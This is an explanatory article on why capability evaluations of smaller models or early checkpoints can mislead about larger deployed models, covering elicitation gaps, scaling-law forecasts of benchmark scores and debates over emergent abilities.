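# Why evaluation results lose validity when a model is tested at one scale and deployed at a larger one

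## What does it mean to test a model at one scale and deploy it at a larger one?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run these tests to find out, among other things, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Many developers have said they will add safeguards if the results show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and listed capability thresholds in nine of them.

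Comparing a score with a threshold makes sense only if the tested model resembles the one people use, and it often does so only loosely. One reason is that testing takes time. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 for makers of the most advanced models, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. Training may continue during that time, so developers often judge a large model partly by tests on a smaller one, its predecessor, or an unfinished version.

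### Scale and the stages of training

Scale means the size of a model or of its training. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts; GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion. Training data is what the model learns from, mostly text, and developers count it in tokens (words or pieces of words). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training, which was about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", which places extra duties on its developer.

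These quantities usually grow together, but not always. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) concluded that no single number captures every aspect of scale. They gave the example of two DeepMind models, Chinchilla and Gopher, where Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but took a similar amount of training compute.

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data, and is meant to allow comparisons between models trained in different ways. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Google estimated that a sixfold rise in effective compute corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large, but warned that the two have no direct relationship. A new model can therefore have much more effective compute than its parameter count suggests.

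In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the model into a usable product through fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a stage between pretraining and post-training, called "mid-training", which the company used to improve specific knowledge and capabilities.

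A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters at one moment in this process. Developers keep many checkpoints and can test any of them. Even a finished product may cover more than one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August of that year, distinguishes "July" and "August" versions because both were in use under the same name in different products.

### Capabilities and tendencies

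The European Commission lists offensive hacking and long-range planning among a model's capabilities. Its separate list of propensities, or tendencies, includes making things up and performing unreliably. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) makes the same distinction, with one part on "concerning propensities" and another on capabilities that can be used for good or harm.

Tests of capability and tests of tendency call for different evidence. If a model reliably solves a hard task even under special conditions, it has the capability. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, since a better prompt or a suitable tool might have produced a success. Drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or more computing per task is called elicitation. To measure a tendency, a tester wants to know how often the model does something under ordinary conditions,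 without being pushed to.

In practice a single score can mix the two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's flagship, scored 48.44% on a test of 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures. Astra refused some of the questions, which reflects a tendency instilled by post-training and has little to do with biological knowledge. After adjusting for refusals, OpenAI put the score at 63.46%. The company counts refusals as successes to get a conservative upper bound, according to an explanation quoted in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. A version of Astra that answered everything would presumably score between the two figures. Both were well above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 36.4%, so the adjustment did not change whether Astra passed it, but it would have with a threshold of 55%.

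### How the tested model and the deployed model come apart

Researchers often work with small models because they can afford to train many of them and vary one thing at a time. This becomes a problem when someone applies the findings to a model far larger than any in the experiment. GPT-3 is an older case of this, although it was very large for its time. With one worked example in the prompt, even the full 175-billion-parameter model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a benchmark (a standard test) that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions.

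Wei and colleagues recount that the remedy turned out to be unnecessary. Google's PaLM kept the same general design, and its score rose well above chance at 540 billion parameters, with roughly eight times GPT-3's training compute. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM, trained with about as much compute as GPT-3, had scored much lower. Careful researchers had mistaken a limit of their model's size for a limit of its design, though we can't tell from one benchmark and a handful of models how often such reversals happen.

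A smaller jump in scale occurs when developers rely on tests of the current model, or of an early checkpoint, to judge the next one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development, security tests come under pressure*, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had run its most demanding tests, which involve fine-tuning the model on specially made data, only on older and less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised the testing of checkpoints instead of final models. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints are nearly identical to the models it releases.

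That answer may well be right for a late checkpoint, but it gets weaker the more training follows. The choice of checkpoint to test still varies. xAI ran all its tests of Grok 4 Fast on a "near-final" checkpoint. For Grok 4.20, it gave outside testers an early snapshot to check which requests the model refuses, but its published results came from the final version unless noted otherwise. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested pre-release checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra.

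The European Commission sometimes lets a developer rely on an earlier model's safety assessment for a new model, mostly when the new model is no more capable. The developer may treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" than the earlier one if its scores on light benchmarks are no higher, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, know of no other difference that would raise the risk, and leave a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty. A more capable successor will normally fail the first condition, so its developer has to assess it afresh.

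Sometimes a model's parameters and training compute stay fixed, and only the amount of use or the inference budget grows. The inference budget is the computing, tokens or attempts that a model may spend on one task. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with extra computing that runs in parallel on each request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company generally treats the ordinary version's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risks. This rule is sensible, but the developer has to guess in advance where extra computing will matter. Growth in the number of users brings a different problem, because a failure too rare to appear in a few thousand test prompts can appear daily among millions of conversations. Under the European Commission's code, inference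 compute, user access, training compute and the passing of time can all trigger new tests.

### Why the old score stays true and the conclusion fails

Larger models usually do better on tests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the high-end score that post-trained models reach for a given amount of pretraining compute. That score rises consistently with compute. The trend is less consistent among purely pretrained models, where a model from one family often scores lower than a smaller one from another.

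Successive models from one company don't improve on every test either. GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical", the company's highest level for cybersecurity. Yet it scored almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of predicting which variants of a virus shell will package successfully (0.528 against 0.529).

If a small model scores 30%, that result stays true of the small model however large its successors grow, but inferences from it to other models or settings become less reliable. Those inferences depend on external validity, the standard term for what the European Commission defines as the quality that makes results usable "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Internal validity concerns whether the result is accurate within the test itself. A test with large samples, clean data and repeated runs can have high internal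 validity but little external validity because it was run on the wrong model.

Randomised trials of AI tools have the same limit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to name the populations, tasks, time frames, settings and AI implementations to which they claim an effect generalises, and to make that claim only where the assumptions behind the transfer plausibly hold. A new version of the AI system counts as a new context.

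*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes a method from the theory of educational and psychological testing to make such assumptions visible. One states the conclusion to be drawn from a score, lists the conditions under which it would follow, and looks for evidence on each. For example, the conclusion "the next model will be below the threshold, because this one scored 30%" requires at least that the next model isn't much more capable, that the testers got close to this model's best performance, and that users won't give the next model much better tools or far more computing power. Any of these conditions could be false, and the 30% score alone isn't evidence for any of them. Good evidence for one step of an inference also doesn't carry over to the next. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) addresses this problem, starting from the premise that stronger claims need more evidence.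 Even strong evidence that a model has some ability doesn't settle what will happen once the model is in use.

### Splitting the error in two

Simple arithmetic can illustrate two of those conditions, growth in the model and weak elicitation. The formula below was devised for this explanation and does not come from the literature.

Let C(s) be what a model of scale s can do on some test and M(s) the score that testers measured. The elicitation gap, G(s) = C(s) − M(s), is the difference between what the model can do and what the testers got it to do. It makes sense for C(s) to include abilities the model would gain from anything users could plausibly add to it. Google's 2024 framework does this by counting capabilities that result from any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through long tasks).

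Now suppose a developer tests a model of scale s₁ and uses the score to judge a larger one of scale s₂. The error is C(s₂) − M(s₁). Subtracting C(s₁) and adding it back gives:

C(s₂) − M(s₁) = [C(s₂) − C(s₁)] + G(s₁)

The bracketed term is growth, or what the larger model can do beyond the smaller one. G(s₁) is the gap between the smaller model's test score and what it could have scored with better elicitation. To use invented numbers, if the smaller model scored 30% but could have reached 40% with better elicitation, and the larger model can reach 65%, the error is 65 − 30 = 35 points, of which 25 come from growth and 10 from weak elicitation.

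Suppose also that the capability threshold is 60%, well above the measured 30%. Growth alone would bring the figure to 55% and the elicitation gap alone would bring it to 40%, both under the threshold. Together they would bring it to 65%, 5 points over. A developer who considered each problem separately could find both tolerable and miss that the larger model crosses the threshold.

The relative size of the two terms varies by case. Growth is likely to dominate when someone applies a result from a small research model to a very large one, but it may be close to zero between a late checkpoint and the final model. If the same model gets a larger inference budget after release, s₁ and s₂ are identical, the bracket is zero, and the whole error is elicitation gap, because the testers gave the model a smaller budget than its users did. The formula has no term for tendencies, so it doesn't account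 for rare failures that appear only with heavy use.

It is also somewhat idealised, because nobody can observe C(s) directly. Testers' best efforts give only a lower bound on it, so they can often show that the gap is at least, say, ten points, but seldom that it is no larger. A score can also overstate ability, which makes G(s) negative. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI cautions that exposure to those flaws in training may have inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling another.

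Much of the work on this problem addresses the growth term. Researchers fit scaling laws, formulas that relate a score to compute, data or model size, and use them to predict the next model's result. Suppose they forecast that the larger model will score 50%, and it scores exactly 50% on the same test but can actually reach 65%. The 15-point difference is G(s₂). A back-test, which checks a forecasting method against a result held back from the fit, would not reveal this gap, because the forecast and the result are both values of M. Adding the smaller model's 10-point gap to the forecast gives 60%, which is closer but still 5 points too low, because the gap grew between the two models.

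## How well do small models predict the scores of larger ones?

Training a large language model is expensive, so developers want to estimate the result beforehand. They usually fit a scaling law to a series of small models and extend the curve to the size they plan to build. *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) describes this as common practice for the most advanced models, including GPT-4. The method works very well for pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token of text, but test scores on capability evaluations are harder to forecast.

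All the methods below estimate the larger model's measured score, the M(s₂) of the previous section, and leave out its elicitation gap.

### The scaling law for loss

For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave it a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and a model that gave it 10% has a loss of 2.30. Pretraining loss averages this over a large sample of text. A common formula for how it changes with scale is:

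L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

In the formula L = E + A·C^(−a), L is the loss and C is the training compute, which researchers often approximate as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because nobody can predict every next word of a text. The other term, A·C^(−a), is the reducible loss. A sets its size, and a sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Researchers find E, A and a by fitting the formula to models they have already trained.

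As an invented example, suppose E is 1.50, a is 0.15 and a small model has a loss of 2.50, so its reducible loss is 1.00. Ten times more compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, which lowers the total loss to 2.21. A hundred times more compute lowers it to 2.00, and a thousand times more to 1.85. Each tenfold increase reduces the loss by less than the one before, but a plot of reducible loss against compute with logarithmic scales on both axes is a straight line, which is easy to extend.

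Loss follows such a line closely partly because pretraining directly reduces it. It is also an average over many predictions, so luck on any one passage hardly affects it. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), for example, tested their models on 30 million tokens of unseen text in *Predictable Scale*. Loss also has no pass mark, so it falls when a model raises its probability for the right token from 1% to 2%, even though the model would still choose a different one. Small models can therefore improve steadily on loss while still getting every hard test question wrong.

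Gadre and colleagues trained small models, none with more than 0.41 billion parameters, using 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. They used these models to predict the loss of two larger runs, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens and a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion. The larger runs took up to about 300 times as much compute as all the small models together. Both predictions were off by 0.7%.

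The formula hides an assumption, because models as different in size as Chinchilla and Gopher can take similar compute, and their losses need not be the same. DeepMind's Chinchilla formula separates model size from training data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Gadre and colleagues found that when they raised the ratio of training tokens (D) to parameters (N), the straight line shifted but its slope stayed about the same. L(C) is therefore safe to use if the large model will have the same ratio as the small ones, or if the forecaster corrects for the change.

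Li and colleagues argue that the Chinchilla formula is incomplete because it assumes that extra data helps models of every size at the same rate. Their formula, Farseer, lets that rate depend on model size. They trained about 1,000 models while developing it, then tested its predictions on six combinations of model size and data that they had left out of the fit. The largest model had 25.1 billion parameters, well outside the fitted range, and Farseer's prediction for it was off by 0.47%. Over all six, Farseer's average error was 0.50%, against 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula. Li and colleagues measured bits per character instead of loss per token, but the two are proportional on a given text, so the percentage errors are the same for both.

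Even for loss, predictions are more accurate when the small models are closer in size to the large one. When Li and colleagues predicted the loss of a 6.4-billion-parameter model from models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, the error was 0.60%. When they included models of up to 5.4 billion, it fell to 0.06%.

These percentages make the forecasts look slightly more accurate than they are, because the total loss includes the irreducible loss, which is the same at every scale. In the invented example, the last tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss from 2.00 to 1.85, an improvement of about 7%. An error of 0.5% of the loss is then about 6% of the improvement the forecaster wanted to predict. That is still a good forecast by most standards.

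### From loss to a test score

A loss of 1.85 doesn't tell a developer whether a model can answer exam questions. One way to find out has two steps. The forecaster predicts the larger model's loss from its scale, then converts that loss into a score with another formula, also fitted to small models. Gadre and colleagues used this conversion:

Err = ε − k·exp(−γL)

Err is the share of questions the model gets wrong, and ε, k and γ are fitted numbers. When the loss is high, the second term is close to zero and the error rate stays near ε. As the loss falls, the error rate drops faster and faster.

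Gadre and colleagues predicted the 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error rate over 17 tasks, using small models that took 20 times less compute. When they trained on RedPajama, a public collection of text, the prediction was off by 0.05% of the actual value. With two other text collections, it was off by 0.14% and 2.94%.

Forecasts for single tasks were much less accurate. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene, they were off by 26% to 82% of the true error rate. If the true error rate were 20%, a miss of 82% would be about 16 percentage points. The best forecast of the average also depended on the choice of small models. When Gadre and colleagues removed the 1.4-billion-parameter model from the conversion step, the error of that forecast rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

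Averages are easier to predict because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI also found, from the published results of many models, that aggregate scores were more predictable than scores on single tasks. This is a problem for safety work because a capability threshold usually concerns one ability, and a developer can't rely on errors in other subjects to cancel the error in that one.

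In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to predict how models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters would score on individual tasks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models on the same data as the two larger ones. The ladder had four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained for four different lengths of time. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two larger models.

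Gadre and colleagues converted loss on general text into a score. The ladder method instead uses task loss, the model's loss on the correct answers to the test questions, and converts it into a score with an S-shaped curve. Over eight multiple-choice tests, the forecasts had an average error of 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions from many subjects, the errors were under one point. On ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions, the forecasts were 10 and 11 points too low.

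Bhagia and colleagues measured how much each test's task loss varied across the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. Tests with noisier loss tended to have larger prediction errors, with a correlation of about 0.8 over ten tests. A developer can run this check before the large model exists. It suggests which forecasts to distrust, but can't show how large their errors will be.

The format of a test also affects whether small models can predict a larger model's score. Bhagia and colleagues mostly scored a model by which answer text it found most probable. When they instead showed the model all the options and asked for a letter, small models did no better than chance, so the ladder provided no usable data to fit. They could predict the letter-choice score on MMLU to within half a point, but only by fitting the conversion curve to checkpoints of the target model itself, which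 for the 7-billion-parameter model required about half of its training.

### How a small error in loss becomes a large error in score

The conversion from loss to score can magnify an error. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the score on a test follows this curve:

score = 1/(1 + exp(20(L − 2.00)))

A developer predicts a loss of 2.00, so the exponent is zero and the predicted score is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. After training, the actual loss is 1.95. The exponent is then 20 × (−0.05) = −1, and the score is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. A 2.5% error in the loss forecast produces an error of 23 percentage points in the score forecast.

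The same error can also be harmless. If the developer had predicted a loss of 1.80 and got 1.75, the score would have been 99% instead of 98%. Near the bottom of the curve, a loss of 2.20 instead of 2.25 would have meant a score of about 2% instead of under 1%. The error matters most in the middle of the curve, where the model is still learning the task. At a predicted loss of 2.00, Farseer's average error of 0.50% would put the loss off by 0.01 and the score off by about 5 points. With the Chinchilla formula's average error of 2.68%, the score could be off by about 25 points.

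Real curves vary in steepness. Near the middle of the curve that Bhagia and colleagues fitted for HellaSwag, a 2.5% error in task loss would change the predicted score by only about 4 or 5 points. The curves were much steeper for another measure they tried, which takes into account how probable the model finds the wrong answers. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two options per question, a value of 0.69 on this measure corresponded to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a 4.7% error in the measure for the 13-billion-parameter model led to a 19.5% error in the score.

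### Fitting the score directly to compute

Extrapolating scores directly avoids having to convert a predicted loss into a score. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in 2023. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models' results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and used it to extrapolate the average log pass rate from about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The GPT-4 technical report presented this as evidence that capabilities can be predicted.

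The forecast covered an average over the problems in one benchmark. OpenAI noted that a model could get worse at an individual problem as it grew, even while the average improved smoothly, so the forecast gave little guidance about any particular problem. It was also a single success that the developer chose and published, so it is hard to tell how often the same method would have failed on other tests.

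Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, examined the approach more systematically. Their formula is:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and A and α are fitted separately for each test. If α is 0.2 and a model scores 50%, −ln Q is 0.69. Ten times more compute multiplies this by 0.63, which gives 0.44 and a score of about 65%. Another tenfold increase raises the score to about 76%.

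In one study, researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a formula to the scores of those that took between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. They then used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as the largest of these. The predictions were off by an average of 2.0 points over 12 tests. The error ranged from 0.5 points on a science quiz to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a worked answer.

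Krajewski and colleagues also ran the two-step method on their own models. Its predictions missed by 4.4 or 4.7 points on average, depending on the conversion curve. The direct formula missed by 1.5 points in the same comparison. They attribute the difference to errors in the predicted loss, which grow when the forecaster converts the loss into a score.

Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they merged their two steps into a single formula, the average error rose above 30 points. Their merged formula had seven constants to fit for each test, using only 16 finished models, and on one test the fit failed so that the predicted score no longer depended on the model's size. The Apple formula has two constants and was fitted to dozens of training budgets with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. Bhagia and colleagues also extrapolated much further. The number of constants probably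 explains more of the disagreement than the number of steps does, although nobody seems to have tested both methods on the same models over the same distance.

Another weakness of a direct fit is that it holds only for models trained on the same mix of data. Krajewski and colleagues trained another set of models on general web text alone, and those models scored near chance on code and mathematics regardless of training compute. A developer who adds a large amount of code to the next model's training data can't expect its coding scores to follow the old curve.

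### Public models and token statistics

A forecaster who can't afford to train a ladder of models can use models that others have trained. Ruan and colleagues proposed "observational" scaling laws for this in 2024. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) summarises the method as fitting an underlying capability axis to the benchmark scores of public models. The forecaster then relates a model's position on that axis to its training compute and to its score on the test being forecast.

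Using public models costs very little and can cover many kinds. But public models differ in architecture, data and training code as well as compute, so a trend across them mixes several causes. Gadre and colleagues raised this objection to Epoch's work, which also used public models, and gave it as a reason to train their own under controlled conditions. Patel and colleagues add that such methods need a broad set of models with meaningful scores. A new test of a dangerous ability doesn't provide that if only a handful of models score above zero.

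Patel and colleagues look for signs of ability in models that still fail the test. They give the model an expert's written solution and record how well it predicts each token. One measure is whether the expert's token was among the model's five most probable choices, and another is how spread out the model's predictions were. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the important steps when it reads them. The researchers average each of ten measures in eight ways, which gives 80 candidate "proxy metrics".

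Patel and colleagues tested forecasts on checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps and predicted scores at the end of training, 1.4 million steps in, or about 18 times as far. Over ten tests, the predictions missed by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a method based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute.

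The proxy metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, they missed by 6.9 points, while the compute curve was almost exactly right. Every checkpoint came from a single training run, so the 18-fold range is in training steps, and the number of parameters never changed. The result is good evidence that an early checkpoint can predict a finished model's scores, but Patel and colleagues leave open whether their curves would hold between small and large models.

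They did use much smaller models, with 4 million to 90 million parameters, for the easier task of predicting which of 25 text collections would produce the best 1-billion-parameter model. With about one hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute, the best proxy put more than 85% of pairs of collections in the right order. Choosing training data requires only the order, whereas checking a model against a capability threshold requires the score itself.

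### What the back-tests found

Most of these studies used tests with fixed answers. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, asked whether forecasts also work when a model has to write its own solutions to mathematics problems. They used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and measured the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds.

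In their back-test, they fitted the curve only to models below some compute limit, predicted the largest model's score, then repeatedly raised the limit and tried again. On school mathematics problems with 1 or 100 attempts, the forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models with at least roughly a thirtieth. Fits to smaller models alone gave larger errors and unstable curves.

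Even the good forecasts were off by about 10% in the negative logarithm of the pass rate, so a true pass rate of 10% would be forecast as about 8% or 13%. Schaeffer and colleagues tested one family of models on 128 problems from each benchmark, so the limit of two orders of magnitude is a rough guide for other models and benchmarks.

The table below lists the back-tests. Their gaps in compute are not strictly comparable, because Gadre et al. and Bhagia et al. compare the target's compute with the total for the small models, while the others compare it with that of the largest run or checkpoint in the fit.

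| Method | Study | Fitted to | Predicted | Gap in compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss only | Gadre and colleagues | Models up to 0.41 billion parameters | Loss of models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion | About 300 times | 0.7% of the loss |
| Loss only | Li and colleagues | Grid of smaller models | Six targets, the largest with 25.1 billion parameters | Well outside the fitted range | 0.47% for the largest, 0.50% on average |
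| Loss, then score | Gadre and colleagues | Models up to 1.4 billion parameters | Error rate of a 6.9-billion model | About 20 times | 0.05% to 2.9% of the 17-task average; up to 82% on one task |
| Task loss, then score | Bhagia and colleagues | 16 models, 0.19 to 1.3 billion parameters | Eight tests on models with 7 and 13 billion | About 30 and 75 times | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average; worst 11 points |
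| Score from compute | Krajewski and colleagues | Runs up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 12 tests on larger runs | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average; worst 5.6 points |
| Proxy metrics | Patel and colleagues | First 80,000 steps of one 7-billion model | Ten tests at the end of the same run | About 18 times | 2.4 points on average; worst 6.9 points |
| Pass rate from compute | Schaeffer and colleagues | Smaller Pythia models and checkpoints | School mathematics, 12-billion model | Reliable within about 100 times | About 10% of the negative log pass rate, for 1 or 100 attempts |

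Average errors of 2 to 4 points are good, and better than the reputation of these methods suggests. Patel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lourie and others that found only a minority of scaling laws for test scores extrapolate reliably. The successful back-tests all rely on favorable conditions, such as consistent training data, a moderate extrapolation distance, and tests on which small models already do better than guessing.

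A close fit to the small models is also weak evidence that a curve will predict larger ones well. On HellaSwag, all the curves that Patel and colleagues compared fitted the early checkpoints well, but the one based on loss missed the final score by 9 points. When Schaeffer and colleagues described scale by parameters and tokens separately, the curve fitted the whole range of models more closely but predicted the largest one no better.

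Back-tests may also overstate the accuracy of real forecasts, because researchers can compare several methods after the answer is known. For ARC-Challenge on the 7-billion-parameter model, Bhagia and colleagues' prediction was off by 10.4 points using task loss but only 0.9 using loss on general web text. On HellaSwag, task loss was more accurate, with an error of 1.2 points against 3.7. Krajewski and colleagues compared their formula with a more flexible curve that allows for a bend, and each was more accurate on six of the twelve tests. Someone forecasting an unfinished model must choose a method before seeing these results, so the range between methods is probably a fairer estimate of the uncertainty than the error of the best one.

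### How far this carries to frontier models

The models in these back-tests are small by current standards. The largest target with a stated training compute is a 32-billion-parameter model, which Bhagia and colleagues predicted from the same ladder as an extra check. Training it took 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a ninth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The forecasts were within 3 points on three of the more stable tests, but errors were higher overall than for the smaller targets. Krajewski and colleagues' largest runs used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, less than was used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The formulas can be applied to larger models, but none of these back-tests checks whether they hold at frontier scale.

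Post-training may be a bigger difference than size between the models in these studies and deployed ones. Almost all of the studies predict the scores of base models, which have only been pretrained. Krajewski and colleagues warn that instruction tuning and later training can reshape test scores and may require new formulas. Frontier models go through a great deal of post-training, including reinforcement learning, which has its own scaling behaviour. A developer could forecast the base model's scores accurately and still mispredict those of the finished model.

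The choice of tests also makes prediction easier. Gadre and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of their 154-million-parameter models scored at least 10 points above chance. Krajewski and colleagues left runs less than 5 points above chance out of their fits because such scores were too noisy. Both choices are reasonable for finding a trend. But small models are all likely to score zero on a test of whether they can plan a cyberattack, and a curve fitted to zeros can't show where scores will begin to rise, if they do.

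Developers have some advantages over academic researchers. They can train a series of smaller models with the same data and methods as the real model, at sizes much closer to it, and they have the checkpoints. Their private forecasts may well be more accurate than the published ones, but outsiders can't check this, because a developer that publishes a successful forecast doesn't have to publish the ones that failed.

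For a safety decision, the worst error on a single test is more relevant than the average. In the previous section's example, the forecast was 50% and the threshold 60%. An average error of 4 points would leave the real score well below the threshold. But the ladder's forecasts for ARC-Challenge were too low by 10 and 11 points, and an error of 11 points would put the real score at 61%.

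## Why do some abilities seem to appear suddenly?

The forecasts in the previous section worked on tests where small models already beat guessing. On some other tests, successively larger models score at chance until one does much better. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them and larger ones have them. They concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. If they are right, a small model's failure on a dangerous task is little evidence that a larger model will also fail.

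### The evidence for sudden jumps

Wei and colleagues collected published results on five families of language models and plotted the scores against training compute. The models were tested "few-shot", meaning the prompt contained a few solved examples and the models received no further training on the task. On eight tests, scores stayed near chance and then rose sharply as compute increased.

One test was adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3's score stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. The score of Google's LaMDA jumped in the same way at 68 billion. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better. Wei and colleagues also counted some prompting techniques,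 such as chain-of-thought prompting, as emergent because they helped only large models.

The difference between GPT-3 and LaMDA suggests that language models don't learn arithmetic at any particular size. Wei and colleagues made the same point, noting that better data could make an ability appear at a smaller scale. They claimed that the behavior of the large models in a family can't be predicted from the small ones.

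### How strict scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the test uses exact match, which gives a point only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is p¹⁰.

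| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 on a ten-token answer removes three of the five expected errors but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 removes another 1.5 errors and adds 49 points.

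The loss on a token is −ln p, so the chance of an exact match on a ten-token answer is exp(−10 × loss). In an invented example, the loss per token is 0.69 for the smallest model in a family and halves with every tenfold increase in parameters. Five models, each ten times larger than the one before, would score 0.1%, 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%. The loss follows a power law throughout, but a researcher who tested only the first and fourth models would see the score rise from 0.1% to 42% and report that an ability had appeared suddenly.

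Small test sets and large gaps between model sizes make abilities seem to appear more suddenly. A model with a true score of 0.1% will get exactly zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo could query had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the last step was a 26-fold increase.

They tested the argument on this family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, the models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one must add, remove or change to reach the right answer, and the jump became a steady improvement. When they generated more test questions, every model in the family scored above chance even under exact match.

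They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had catalogued there appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grade. The second gives 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Both rules are common, so some of this concentration would arise anyway. In a more direct test, they rescored LaMDA's published outputs with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps seen under multiple-choice grade disappeared.

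Finally, the researchers created apparent jumps in ability on purpose. Small image-processing networks improved smoothly by an ordinary measure of error, but seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the researchers counted only the images that a network had reproduced to within a fixed error.

The p¹⁰ formula is a simplification, as *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* acknowledges, because a model's errors aren't independent. If mistakes cluster in the same answers, more answers will be entirely right than the formula predicts. The paper also explicitly leaves open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities, and claims only that some reported ones appear to be products of the analysis.

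Wei and colleagues found that on six BIG-Bench tests, the loss on the right answers improved as small models got larger, even while their scores stayed flat. But they couldn't tell from this at what scale the scores would start to rise.

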